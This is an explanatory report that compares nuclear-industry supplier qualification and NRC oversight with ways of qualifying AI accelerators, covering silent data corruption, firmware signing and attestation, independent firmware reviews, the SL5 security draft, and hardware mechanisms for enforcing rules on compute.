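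Inspections can also make workplaces safer. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had randomly chosen for safety inspections with 409 similar workplaces that it hadn't chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. But when Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of pollution inspections at some plants in another Gujarat experiment, by adding randomly chosen visits, compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's own inspectors had been better at finding the worst polluters than the random visits were, which gives some support to the NRC's practice of choosing most of its supplier inspections by judgement.

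None of these studies counted defective safety parts, so the size of the effects in nuclear power or aviation is uncertain. The Gujarat findings apply least to the joint audits of American nuclear suppliers, because those auditors work for the customers. They apply more to testing laboratories, which often depend on the manufacturer for their fees, as the South Korean cable tester did. An operator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing and paying the laboratory itself, having the results sent directly to its engineers, and having a few samples retested elsewhere.

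## How much supplier oversight is worth its cost?

Overly strict qualification can leave an operator with very few suppliers. The American nuclear industry says this is already happening, and in July 2026 the NRC proposed lighter quality rules for some new plants. The dispute is about which quality standard suppliers should follow and whether a third party should inspect them, two questions that are easy to confuse.

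### The industry's case

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Utilization of ISO 9001 and Other Non-nuclear Suppliers for Safety-related Applications* (2025), known as NEI 22-04, sets out the industry's complaint that plant closures and the cost of NQA-1 programmes drove suppliers away. Developers now need safety-related parts for the reactors they want to build, but NEI says established industrial manufacturers are reluctant to set up an NQA-1 programme alongside the quality system they already run for other customers. It warns of shortages, backlogs and higher costs.

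A shrinking market can drive out a good supplier. Suppose, for illustration, that an NQA-1 programme costs a relay maker $300,000 a year in staff, audits and records. If the company sells $6 million of relays a year to nuclear plants, the programme takes 5% of that revenue. If sales fall to $600,000, it takes half, and the company will probably leave the market even though its relays are as good as ever. A revival in reactor construction would make the programme affordable again. NEI's summary does not separate the loss caused by the closures from the loss caused by the cost of the programmes.

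In *A 21st Century Nuclear Industry Needs a 21st Century Quality Approach*, a presentation for NEI, Richter (2026) also argues that strict reliance on NQA-1 pushes operators towards commercial-grade dedication, which he considers riskier than having a supplier build the part to nuclear requirements from the start. He cites a 2025 NRC notice about repeated problems with dedication, including unidentified critical characteristics, missing documents, and uncontrolled digital devices inside equipment.

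The argument works well for hidden digital devices. A manufacturer that has agreed to report design changes is more likely to mention a new chip than one selling from a catalogue. It works less well for critical characteristics that nobody identified, because missing them is usually the dedicator's mistake. Under NEI's method, purchasers would still have to work out what the part needs, and an engineer who overlooks a property during dedication may also leave it out of the purchase order.

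### Buying from an ISO 9001 company

ISO 9001 describes how a company should manage its work to consistently meet its customers' requirements and the law. Appendix B has the narrower purpose of assuring that safety equipment will protect the public. In 2003, NRC staff and EPRI each compared the two and concluded that ISO 9001 could satisfy Appendix B only with extra requirements.

NEI wants the purchaser to supply those extra requirements. Suppose an operator wants relays from an industrial manufacturer with an ISO 9001 certificate. The operator first decides which parts of Appendix B apply to the relay. If making it involves no welding, for example, the rules for qualifying welders don't apply. The operator then compares the manufacturer's quality system with the parts that do, which NEI calls a gap assessment. It might find that the manufacturer throws away test records after five years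 and never audits its plastics supplier. The operator can fill these gaps by adding requirements to the purchase order, or by doing some of the work itself under its own quality programme.

The method moves more of the work from the supplier to the purchaser. The nuclear rules still apply in the supply chain, because the purchaser must already have a programme that complies with Appendix B. NEI proposes no change to product qualification, so the relay must still pass the same earthquake and heat tests.

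Other industries have similarly added requirements for their own fields to ISO 9001. Medical device makers use ISO 13485, railway suppliers use ISO 22163, and the petroleum industry uses ISO 29001. NEI takes this as evidence that the approach works, but it also means that none of these industries considered ISO 9001 sufficient by itself. An equivalent for nuclear suppliers, ISO 19443, has existed since 2018, but NEI says few companies use it and that it may still fall short of Appendix B.

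| Standard | Intended users | Position in American nuclear regulation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQA-1 | Nuclear facilities and their suppliers | The NRC accepts it for meeting Appendix B | Many industrial companies don't want a second quality programme |
| ISO 9001 | Any organisation | Operators can buy from certified companies through dedication; NEI wants a more direct route | It needs extra nuclear requirements |
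| ISO 19443 | Nuclear suppliers | The NRC used it as the basis for proposed Appendix T | Few suppliers have adopted it |

NEI asked the NRC to endorse its method on 22 May 2025. The NRC received letters about it from NUPIC, from the committee responsible for NQA-1, from the reactor developer Radiant and from a member of the public. NRC staff held a public meeting with NEI that September and sent initial comments on 14 November, but the NRC was still reviewing the method in December. Until the NRC endorses the method, an operator that wants to use it would have to make its own case for it to the NRC.

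### What Appendix T would change

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would go further than NEI 22-04 by giving some operators a voluntary alternative to Appendix B itself, called Appendix T. The NRC acknowledges complaints that Appendix B has barely changed since 1970, is hard to adapt to low-risk work, does not explicitly address software, and is unfamiliar to many suppliers outside the nuclear industry.

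Appendix T would have 11 criteria in place of 18:

- **Management:** the quality programme, staff training, quality improvement, and documents and records.
- **Performance:** work processes, design, procurement, inspection and acceptance testing, and the care of equipment in storage.
- **Assessment:** reviews by the organisation's own management, and independent reviews.

A separate part covers software, including programs engineers use to analyse a design. Operators would have to match the strictness of their controls to each item's importance to safety. They could choose NQA-1 or another suitable industry standard, but would have to identify and fill any gaps between that standard and Appendix T.

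Only companies applying to build or operate a repeat of an existing plant could use the option. The application would have to name the first plant of that design and include the applicant's procedures for carrying out the new requirements. The applicant could not change the classification, design, or method of manufacture, construction or operation of the equipment that Appendix T covers. Appendix T would not help plants already running find a new relay maker, whereas NEI's method could.

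One of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) stated aims is "the removal, when appropriate, of NRC oversight of suppliers". When a company applies to build the first plant of its kind, detailed designs and quality procedures are often unfinished, so the NRC inspects suppliers during licensing and construction to check what they actually make. By the time a company builds another plant of the same design, the design should be complete, and the NRC should already have checked the list of safety equipment and the manufacturing methods. The NRC therefore says that more inspections "may be unnecessary", especially at companies it has already visited.

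In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026), a transcript from 8 July, Deanna Zhang of the NRC staff said that an earlier draft stated that this oversight would end. The commissioners had the staff soften the wording to "may." She said the NRC could still inspect a supplier after a serious manufacturing problem, a defect report, an allegation, or a problem abroad that also affected American plants. In practice, "when appropriate" seems to mean that routine inspections would stop and the NRC would visit a supplier only after a sign of trouble.

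The NRC's reasoning is sound for design. If engineers have shown that a relay survives an earthquake, they gain little by repeating the work for an identical relay at the next plant. The reasoning is weaker for manufacturing, because a factory can follow an approved method for the first plant and depart from it for the second. Creusot Forge was an experienced manufacturer, but its records were inaccurate.

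The three conditions also concern the plant's design and the applicant's procedures, and do not require the repeat plant to use the same suppliers. A company that had never made a nuclear part could supply the relays, as long as it used the same design and manufacturing method. The NRC seems aware of this problem. It asked the public how Appendix T might extend to first and existing plants, and gave inspections of repeat plants' new suppliers as an example of a possible safeguard.

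### The safety advisers' support and doubts

Congress requires the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts, to advise the NRC on reactor hazards and proposed safety standards. In a letter to the NRC's chairman dated 24 July, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the committee supports the wider rule "at a high level". It considers Appendix T an adequate replacement for Appendix B at repeat plants.

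The committee had two main reservations about Appendix T. A supplier selling to both first and repeat plants might have to run two quality programmes, which is the burden the reform is meant to reduce, so the committee suggested that the NRC reconsider limiting Appendix T to repeat plants. It also found the scope unclear for equipment that matters to safety but doesn't meet the legal definition of safety-related. For example, the software requirement covers safety functions under the conditions the plant is designed for, so it could leave out digital controls that provide a further layer of protection.

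Neither reservation is about ending routine supplier inspections. The committee warned more generally that removing detailed requirements could create new weaknesses, and that working so quickly could leave contradictions in the rule.

Individual members disagreed about extending Appendix T. At the July meeting, Walter Kirchner described NQA-1 as a standard for product safety and the ISO approach as one for managing a process. He thought Appendix T was probably right for widening the supply chain for repeat plants but would dilute quality at a first plant. His distinction is slightly overstated, since NQA-1 also covers training, records and corrective action. But an unproven design is a bigger concern at a first plant, and good management can't make up for it.

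Craig Harrington, another member, pointed out a problem with requiring the manufacturing method to stay the same. If a supplier finds a better way to make an important part after the first few repeat plants, the next applicant might have to return to Appendix B to use it. The NRC could allow small improvements, but every exception would weaken its reason for not inspecting the factory again.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected to the rule's overall direction. He argued that public confidence depends on uniform standards, such as Appendix B, that leave little to the judgement of Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff. He also said his organisation had not had enough time to study the proposal. He made these remarks to the committee, and they do not count as formal comments on the rule, which the NRC allowed 45 days after publication to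 submit. In July the NRC expected to publish the final rule around 29 December 2026, to take effect 30 days later.

### Which costs are known?

There is little evidence on costs. Neither NEI's summary of its case nor Richter's presentation gives the number of suppliers that have left or the cost of an NQA-1 programme. The NRC estimates that its proposed rule would save the agency and the industry a combined $1.86 billion, or $802 million with future savings discounted at 7% a year. But the rule has 17 parts, covering subjects such as emergency planning and the length of operating licences, so we can't tell from this estimate how much Appendix T alone would save.

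The cost of the NRC's inspections is easier to estimate. At 560 hours each, the 13 visits in fiscal 2025 would have taken about 7,300 hours, or roughly a year's work for four people. This leaves out travel, management and the time suppliers spend answering questions, but the total is probably small compared with the cost of quality programmes at hundreds of suppliers and the operators' own audits.

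Letting a company keep its existing quality system, one half of the reform, could therefore remove much of the expense that NEI complains about. The other half, ending routine NRC inspections, would save much less and would not spare any supplier the cost of a second quality programme. The NRC could accept more quality standards and still inspect suppliers.

The operator would still do most of the checking, because Appendix T requires it to assess and audit suppliers and to verify what they deliver. The operator would also need NRC approval for every change to its quality management system, whereas it now needs approval only for changes that reduce its commitments. The NRC has asked the public whether to relax this requirement.

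The NRC visits so few suppliers that most would hardly notice if the inspections stopped, but nobody would then check the operators' audits. An operator's auditors may overlook a weakness because their company needs the part urgently or because they know the supplier well. NRC inspectors don't need the part, and they can warn other plants about what they find. Richter's own evidence about dedication came from an NRC notice, and with fewer inspections the NRC would probably have less to put in such notices.

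Inspections prompted by signs of trouble would catch some cases. Informants exposed the South Korean forgeries, and a similar allegation could still lead the NRC to inspect a factory. But this depends on someone noticing the fault and reporting it. Companies new to nuclear work are the most likely to misunderstand their duty to report defects, and the reform is partly meant to attract them.

### A wide market or a strict one?

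More competition among suppliers has safety benefits as well as lowering prices. An operator with several suppliers to choose from can credibly threaten to drop a bad one, and can more easily insist on a factory visit than an operator that depends on a dominant manufacturer, as buyers of AI chips do. Shortages can push buyers towards old stock or unfamiliar brokers, which gives counterfeiters an opportunity.

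But more suppliers also need more supervision. An operator that can carry out 20 audits a year can visit each of 60 suppliers once every three years. If its list grows to 120, visiting them all will take six years unless it hires more auditors or shares more audits.

How strict entry affects the risk from bad parts depends partly on whether the concern is one plant or all of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that strict entry leaves a single relay maker with a 2% chance each year of shipping a dangerous batch, while looser entry produces five makers of equal size, each with a 4% chance. The chance that at least one of the five ships a dangerous batch in a given year is 1 − 0.96^5, or about 18%. For a plant that buys from one of them, the chance that its own supplier does so is 4%, twice what it was with the single maker. But a bad batch from the single maker could reach every plant,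 while one from any of the five would reach only about a fifth of them. That advantage shrinks if all five buy their plastic from the same sub-tier supplier.

Strict entry requirements for suppliers are most useful for parts whose failure would be serious and whose faults an operator can't find on delivery. These include large forgings, which may have been poorly heat-treated, and devices whose software may have been poorly developed. An operator that can test every unit for the property that matters, such as a relay's pick-up voltage, risks less by trying an unfamiliar company.

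If the NRC opens the market to companies without nuclear experience, those companies will have the shortest records and be the least familiar to the operators' auditors. It would make sense to use some of the 13 yearly inspections on them, at least for their first few orders.

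## How could an AI accelerator and its makers be qualified?

To qualify an accelerator, an AI laboratory has to know how the chip could fail. The chip could calculate wrongly or have flaws in its security features. An attacker could replace its firmware, the software built into the device, or alter its circuits before delivery. A dealer could sell a counterfeit. Companies have documented calculation errors and security flaws in accelerators. The other concerns are based mainly on what attackers are able to do.

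### Calculation errors that raise no alarm

A defective chip often crashes or reports an error. It can also cause silent data corruption, where a program finishes normally but gives a wrong result. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Google's machines to estimate that about 5,000 in every million chips have manufacturing defects that the factory's tests missed, while the industry expects 500 or fewer. About 1,000 in every million chips can cause silent errors, although the rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms. These figures cover ordinary processors as well as accelerators.

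At these rates, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would have about 50 defective chips over its lifetime, and about ten of them could silently produce wrong results. Accelerators that Google already knew to be defective made a median of about one error per 1,100 hours of checked training.

The Chinese company ByteDance has measured how often such errors occur in training. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Aegis system, which checks calculations while a model trains. Over 35 million GPU-hours, Aegis found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, a rate that would mean roughly one incident every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, so without Aegis the engineers might never have noticed the other 15. Incidents became rarer as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs.

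Testing chips on delivery would catch only some of these faults. A faulty chip may go wrong only in certain calculations with certain numbers, and factories rarely test a chip for more than a few minutes. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance by repeating the work that had exposed each fault. Some GPUs made an error every time, while the rarest error occurred about once in 100 million attempts. In the researchers' experience, standard stress tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs. When Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostics on eight faulty machines, the tests identified only two. All eight had passed strict tests before entering service, so the sample excluded the faults that are easiest to find.

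Many faults also appear after deployment. On one Google platform, a few days of testing before use found only 12% of the machines that eventually proved defective. ByteDance found 25% of its cases before deployment and 40% about a year afterwards. Zheng and colleagues attribute the later faults to gradual wear, while Mitra and colleagues attribute them to manufacturing defects, some of which worsen early in a chip's life. In either case, the operator has to keep checking its accelerators after accepting them. These checks need not slow training much, since Aegis slowed ByteDance's by only 0.86%.

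It is harder to find and correct the cause, as American nuclear suppliers must do for significant faults. Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back for detailed analysis. The manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of those, partly because a manufacturer often can't run its customer's full workload.

The known damage from silent errors is mostly wasted computing and spoiled training runs. Meta (2025) warns that these errors can also affect the answers a finished model gives. A wrong calculation could in principle make a safety filter allow a dangerous request, but that is a much less direct route to serious harm than model theft.

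### Security flaws, tampering and counterfeits

In May 2026 the chip designer AMD (2026) published a list of flaws in its graphics products, including their firmware. One flaw could let an administrator of one virtual machine reach GPU resources shared with another customer's virtual machine. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) lists the Instinct MI210, a data-centre accelerator, among the affected products, and recorded no known attacks when AMD published the flaw. AMD also found that a monitoring tool for its GPUs, when installed in one particular way, accepted commands from anyone on the network, which could let a remote attacker change a GPU's settings. These disclosures don't show that AMD's chips are less secure than those of a company that publishes fewer flaws.

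A security feature can also work as designed and still offer too little protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a proposed standard for defending AI against the most capable states, gives Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators as an example. Blackwell relies on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate the accelerator's memory and verify its code. Commercial chip makers also don't design against physical attacks.

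*Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a technical report on chips that could enforce rules about AI development, describes a known attack in which someone briefly disturbs a chip's voltage as it checks the firmware's signature. A chip without protection against this may accept altered firmware that its maker never approved. The attacker needs physical access to the chip, so guarding the building helps.

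A state might instead alter the chip during design, fabrication or packaging. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor built in during manufacture could bypass every other security feature. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, says in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a complex supply chain creates opportunities for counterfeiting. Neither document reports a known incident. The counterfeit circuit breakers in American nuclear plants show that counterfeiting is a realistic threat for other equipment.

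### Signed firmware and attestation

The usual defence against altered firmware starts with a root of trust, the small part of a device that is trusted first and checks the rest. The maker signs each firmware version with a secret key. When the accelerator starts, the root of trust checks the signature using information fixed in the hardware during manufacture and blocks any firmware that fails. Some devices also reject versions older than the last approved one, so an attacker can't reinstall an old version with a known flaw.

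A valid signature shows that the maker approved the firmware, but the firmware may still contain mistakes. AMD's flawed firmware came from AMD, so a signature check would have accepted it. The check also fails if somebody steals the maker's secret key.

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip designers can build into their own products. Outsiders can examine its code, and the security company NCC Group has audited its permanent start-up code and its firmware. A laboratory can't assume that this scrutiny covers an accelerator containing Caliptra, because the chip designer might connect Caliptra badly to the rest of the chip, or the foundry might alter it.

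Attestation lets a laboratory check an accelerator from a distance. Suppose the laboratory stores its model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, in encrypted form. Before an accelerator can load them, it has to obtain the decryption key:

1. The laboratory's server sends the accelerator a random number, so that the accelerator can't reuse an old answer.
2. The accelerator returns the number with a fingerprint of its firmware, and signs both with a secret key built into the chip.
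3. The server uses the maker's certificate to check that the signature came from a genuine device.
4. The server compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions, and releases the decryption key only if it matches.

The last step is essential because, as the Trusted Computing Group points out, attestation does not improve security if a server records the results and nobody looks at them.

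A successful check is good evidence that a device with a certified key is running approved firmware. It doesn't show whether someone altered the circuits before the maker issued the certificate. The fingerprint is also only as reliable as the review of the software it identifies. If a government forced a cloud company to install a compromised version and approve its fingerprint, the check would still succeed. Some flaws can also cause a device to misreport its own state.

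False alarms are a problem too. An AI supercomputer needs nearly all of its parts to work, so one false alarm could cause hardware worth millions of dollars to be rejected. Staff who see frequent false alarms will also be tempted to overrule a genuine one.

### Independent firmware reviews

In 2023, the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared standards for data-centre hardware, introduced S.A.F.E., a programme for reviewing firmware. Large buyers had previously arranged their own security audits, and Microsoft says the results usually reached only the data-centre company concerned. Microsoft and Google helped set up S.A.F.E. so that many customers could use one review.

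The device maker chooses a reviewer from an approved list. The reviewer examines the firmware, writes a confidential report for the maker, and signs a short report for publication. According to the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*, one aim is to reduce makers' reluctance to share source code, since they can give the code to an independent reviewer instead of to customers.

An OCP S.A.F.E. review is weaker evidence than its name suggests. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) explain in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* that the review has no pass or fail result. It gives assurance only that a reviewer has examined the firmware using a common method. The Open Compute Project nevertheless calls a reviewed device an "approved product", which a buyer could easily mistake for a pass. The buyer should read the review's short report and check that it covers the exact firmware version on the accelerators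 delivered.

The programme now has a companion, S.O.L.I.D., which sets baseline security requirements. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* recommends reviewing a nearly finished product against them, while the maker can still fix any problems. The report can then confirm that the product meets the requirements, which is much closer to what a purchaser needs.

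Reviews of the chip itself are less complete. IOActive (2026), which helped develop the S.A.F.E. programme and sells reviews under it, says that the most sensitive parts of a chip may need physical attack tests and, "ideally", a review of the detailed circuit design. The design review would require the maker to reveal some of its most valuable secrets. IOActive (2026) also reported growing interest in S.A.F.E. at an industry meeting in August, though it benefits from demand for the programme.

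Letting the maker choose its reviewer creates the conflict of interest that the Gujarat pollution experiment exposed. Accelerator buyers could reduce this conflict by choosing the S.A.F.E. reviewer together, much as American nuclear utilities share auditors.

### Looking inside the chip

Physical inspection can catch crude tampering. X-rays might reveal an extra component in the package, and electrical tests might expose a cheaper chip with a false label. A small change among tens of billions of transistors is much harder to find. To map the circuits fully, a laboratory has to strip the chip layer by layer, which destroys it. The inspectors then need the maker's design files to compare with the circuits they found. Even if the two match perfectly, the design itself could contain a backdoor.

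Checking chips during manufacture avoids some of these problems. NIST's *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (2026) reports that a speaker from IBM, at a NIST event in January, described a way to detect malicious tampering during fabrication without destroying chips. The method uses data collected on the production line, so an AI laboratory would need the foundry's cooperation and would have to trust that an attacker inside the foundry hadn't falsified the data.

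### The SL5 standard

The SL5 draft combines many of these checks with controls on suppliers. The term "Security Level 5" comes from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and means protection that could plausibly stop the most important operations of the most capable states. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

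Six people wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, according to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The draft thanks contributors including OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, but says their names don't necessarily imply endorsement.

The controls on suppliers resemble those in nuclear power. The laboratory would keep an inventory of its direct suppliers, ranked by how critical they are. It would continuously assess all suppliers against the same baseline of criteria, such as security, quality and authenticity. Contracts would require suppliers to impose these requirements on their own suppliers, and the laboratory would also examine companies further up the supply chain. It would screen the people who develop critical hardware and buy from several suppliers where the market allows.

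The laboratory would also have to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to verify that:

- the server can't read the accelerator's protected memory
- attestation produces valid cryptographic proofs
- the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware.

These tests are practical because the tester can try to break each feature and see what happens. The draft doesn't specify how many accelerators to test. It also leaves each organisation to decide how often to review a supplier, and mostly refers readers to existing federal guidance for the details. A nuclear auditor would need a more detailed standard, like NQA-1, which supplies the detail for Appendix B.

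SL5 is a proposal with no legal force. The draft is version 0.1, dated March 2026, and was released more widely in May. No laboratory appears to have announced adopting it, and full adoption may not yet be possible. SL5 lists the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question. According to the draft, current accelerators cannot stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to extract data.

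The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding new security hardware to all the leading accelerator designs could take one to four years once the makers start work. Laboratories that want these features by then therefore need to negotiate them now. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend asking before makers finish their designs.

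### Dedicating an accelerator

Commercial-grade dedication, the nuclear industry's method for accepting ordinary commercial parts, shows how fully a laboratory could qualify the chips it can buy today. As with a relay, the method starts from the part's function. This table gives illustrative criteria for an accelerator whose assigned function is to protect model weights from anyone who controls the server, intercepts its traffic or steals the chip.

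| Critical characteristic | Criterion | Method | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine identity | Valid certificate; serial number matches the maker's shipping record | Attestation of every unit on receipt | Whether someone altered the unit before the maker certified it |
| Firmware control | Rejects unsigned, altered and outdated firmware | Try to load each kind on every unit | Voltage attacks; theft of the maker's signing key |
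| Firmware quality | No serious flaw left open in this exact version | S.A.F.E. review, with access to the confidential report | Flaws the reviewer missed; later versions |
| Memory isolation | A server administrator can't read protected memory | Attack a sample | Untried routes; harmful combinations of permitted operations |
| Encrypted links | Intercepted traffic between accelerators is unreadable | Intercept traffic on a sample | Leaks through timing or power use |
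| Accurate attestation | The report changes whenever the tester changes the firmware or a security setting | Test a sample | Flaws that allow a false report |
| Protected keys | Experts fail to extract a key in 20 days of physical attack | Test a few units to destruction | Attackers with more time or better equipment |
| Unaltered circuits | The chip matches the reviewed design | Watch fabrication and packaging; strip and map a sample | Every chip that nobody mapped |

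The table omits calculation errors because a wrong multiplication doesn't normally expose the weights. A laboratory that relied on the same accelerator to run a safety filter would have to add them, and keep testing the accelerator in service, since many of these faults appear months after delivery.

A good performance record, which nuclear dedicators can use as supporting evidence, is weak evidence that an AI accelerator is secure. A relay's failure usually shows up in its record, but a chip with a backdoor could work perfectly for years, and any theft through the backdoor might go unnoticed.

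The memory isolation row would be a problem for Blackwell because its protection depends partly on the server's main processor, so the laboratory would have to dedicate that processor too. The firmware row is also difficult for an ordinary customer, who may see only the short public report.

The most serious obstacle is in the last row. A buyer has to verify every critical characteristic, so no laboratory could currently dedicate an accelerator to resist a state that can tamper with the chip during manufacture. A laboratory could dedicate the same accelerator for a narrower purpose, resisting an intruder who controls the server's software.

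Other barriers would then have to protect the weights from a compromised chip. The SL5 draft would physically limit how fast data can leave the area where the weights are kept. For example, copying the weights of a hypothetical two-terabyte model at one megabit per second would take about six months. The limit would work even if the accelerator has a backdoor, and it would give guards and monitoring software time to notice the copying.

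### Why sampling fails against sabotage

The sampling formula from nuclear dedication works for random defects that are reasonably common, but an attacker may need to alter only one unit. A 1% defect limit requires a random sample of 299. If one accelerator in a delivery of 10,000 has an altered circuit, a sample of that size has about a 3% chance (299/10,000) of including it. The laboratory would have to test 9,500 accelerators for a 95% chance of including it.

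A test can miss the altered unit even when the sample includes it. If the test detects the alteration half the time, the chance of finding the unit in a sample of 299 falls to about 1.5%. A test that destroys the chip is useless at this scale, because the laboratory would have to destroy almost everything it bought.

An attacker who knows the procedure can do even better by swapping an accelerator after the tests. The laboratory should therefore choose its sample at the data centre where it will use the chips and guard the rest of the delivery from then on.

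The number of accelerators an attacker must alter depends partly on how the laboratory designs its systems. One may be enough if any accelerator can obtain a key to the whole model, but the attacker may need many if each can decrypt only a small part. If 100 of the 10,000 units are altered, a sample of 299 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, so sampling becomes useful again if the test can recognise the alteration.

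An attacker who altered the design before production would put the same backdoor in every chip. Any sample would then include it, so the laboratory could concentrate on examining one or two chips thoroughly. The laboratory would still have to recognise the backdoor, so access to the design matters more than a larger sample.

### What if the chip maker refuses?

Much of this depends on the maker's cooperation. A laboratory that needs thousands of advanced accelerators has little leverage, because it has few other suppliers and a leading designer can sell the same chips to a competitor that demands less scrutiny. Chip designers likewise have little leverage over the few foundries they depend on. Some refusals would be reasonable, since large cloud companies increasingly design their own accelerators and an audit could reveal a rival's secrets to them.

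Joint audits address that last concern, because customers receive an independent reviewer's findings without seeing the secrets themselves. They also spread the cost and let small laboratories benefit from large companies' bargaining power. Speakers from Google and Microsoft said at the NIST event that cloud companies can't verify on their own that their hardware is authentic. The largest buyers probably have enough influence to make a S.A.F.E. review a condition of purchase. They would find it harder to get an auditor into a foundry, because most of them have no contract with the foundry.

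Governments could use their own purchasing to demand more from chip makers. The SL5 draft says private companies can use the American Trusted Foundry programme only if they are working for the government. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level of security, which could give chip makers a stronger reason to cooperate. But a chip maker could decide that one demanding government customer isn't worth the cost, as some suppliers did with the nuclear market. The government would have more success asking for features that commercial customers also want, such as better attestation.

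Insurance is a weaker option. An insurer could charge a laboratory less if its accelerators had independent reviews, and an insurer with many clients could set a common standard. But insurers need data on past losses to set a price, and a state's theft of a frontier model would be rare and extremely expensive. The insurer's contract would also be with the laboratory, so if the chip maker refused an audit, the laboratory would pay the higher premium.

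The biggest buyers can design their own chips instead of relying on another company's design. This gives them access to the circuit design and firmware, although they still need a foundry. Their customers may lose a safeguard, because the Trusted Computing Group notes that collusion is less likely when the chip maker and the cloud company are separate. A laboratory renting chips from a cloud company that designed them would have even more reason to want an outside review.

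Joint firmware reviews are the most realistic place to start, because the programme already exists and reviewers don't need to enter a factory. Buyers could strengthen the reviews by choosing the reviewer, insisting on the S.O.L.I.D. requirements and asking to see serious findings in confidence. Until an independent party can also check fabrication and packaging, a laboratory facing a hostile state should assume that some of its accelerators could be compromised and limit what each one can access.

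## Who would vouch for chips that enforce rules?

The checks described so far protect an accelerator's owner from outsiders. Some researchers and lawmakers also want accelerators that enforce rules on their owners, for example by reporting their location or running only with permission. Such a chip would be a safety-relevant component in the strict sense, because its failure would disable a safeguard. It would also be harder to qualify than a relay, because the company housing it may want it to fail.

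### Checking where a chip is

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a server quickly. As in attestation, the chip uses its private key to sign a random number from the server, and the server also times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A cheat can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but not closer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

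The weak point is the private key, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If a smuggler copied the key out of a chip, a computer in an approved country could respond in the chip's place while the chip ran elsewhere.

An outside party would therefore have to test whether a well-equipped owner could extract the key. At the factory, it would need to confirm that each chip gets its own key and that nobody keeps a copy. It should also compare the number of certificates with the number of chips, because a spare certificate could let someone pass off an ordinary computer as an accelerator. It would also need to check where the timing servers are, since the result depends on their locations.

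### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would put the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) says this "guarantee processor" would control everything that enters or leaves the accelerator. The processor could certify that a developer used less than a certain amount of computing to train a model, without revealing how the model works, and could block work that breaks a rule. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would wipe its keys and could permanently disable the accelerator.

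Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor's design to be public, so that auditors can compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. This is more realistic than publishing the design of a whole accelerator, because the processor can be small and needn't contain trade secrets. Another option is to fit an accelerator with three guarantee processors from different makers and accept the majority's answer, but a single compromised processor might be able to sabotage the accelerator.

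The enclosure is harder to audit. FIPS 140, an American certification standard, already covers devices that guard cryptographic keys, but in April 2025 only four devices on sale had its highest rating. Their makers publish little about how they detect tampering, to make attacks harder, and this secrecy conflicts with having a design that anyone can inspect. An accelerator's enclosure must also let out far more heat than the enclosures of these devices.

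An inspector would have to make sure during manufacture that every accelerator gets its enclosure. If a separate company fits the enclosures later, someone could divert some accelerators first. The keys for updating the guarantee processor matter just as much. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each device might have to install an update every three months or stop working, so whoever controls the updates could change the rules for every device, or shut them all down.

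### Embedded off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across the accelerator, each controlling an essential operation. Every block is off when the chip starts. The block generates a random number, and an authority signs a licence for that number. The block then allows a fixed amount of work before it needs another licence. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

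Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. Ansari considers the block size optimistic, because defences against voltage attacks and leaks through power use would need more circuitry.

An auditor would first check the chip's layout to confirm that all calculations pass through several blocks, because otherwise a programmer could write software that avoids those blocks. After manufacture, Petrie would have auditors take apart and photograph a sample of chips to look for changes.

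In the main design, the blocks hold only public keys, so an attacker has no secret to extract from them. The risk moves to the authority that signs the licences, which holds the private keys. Someone who stole those keys could license every chip, and destroying them all would permanently disable every chip. Backups protect against destruction but create more copies that could be stolen.

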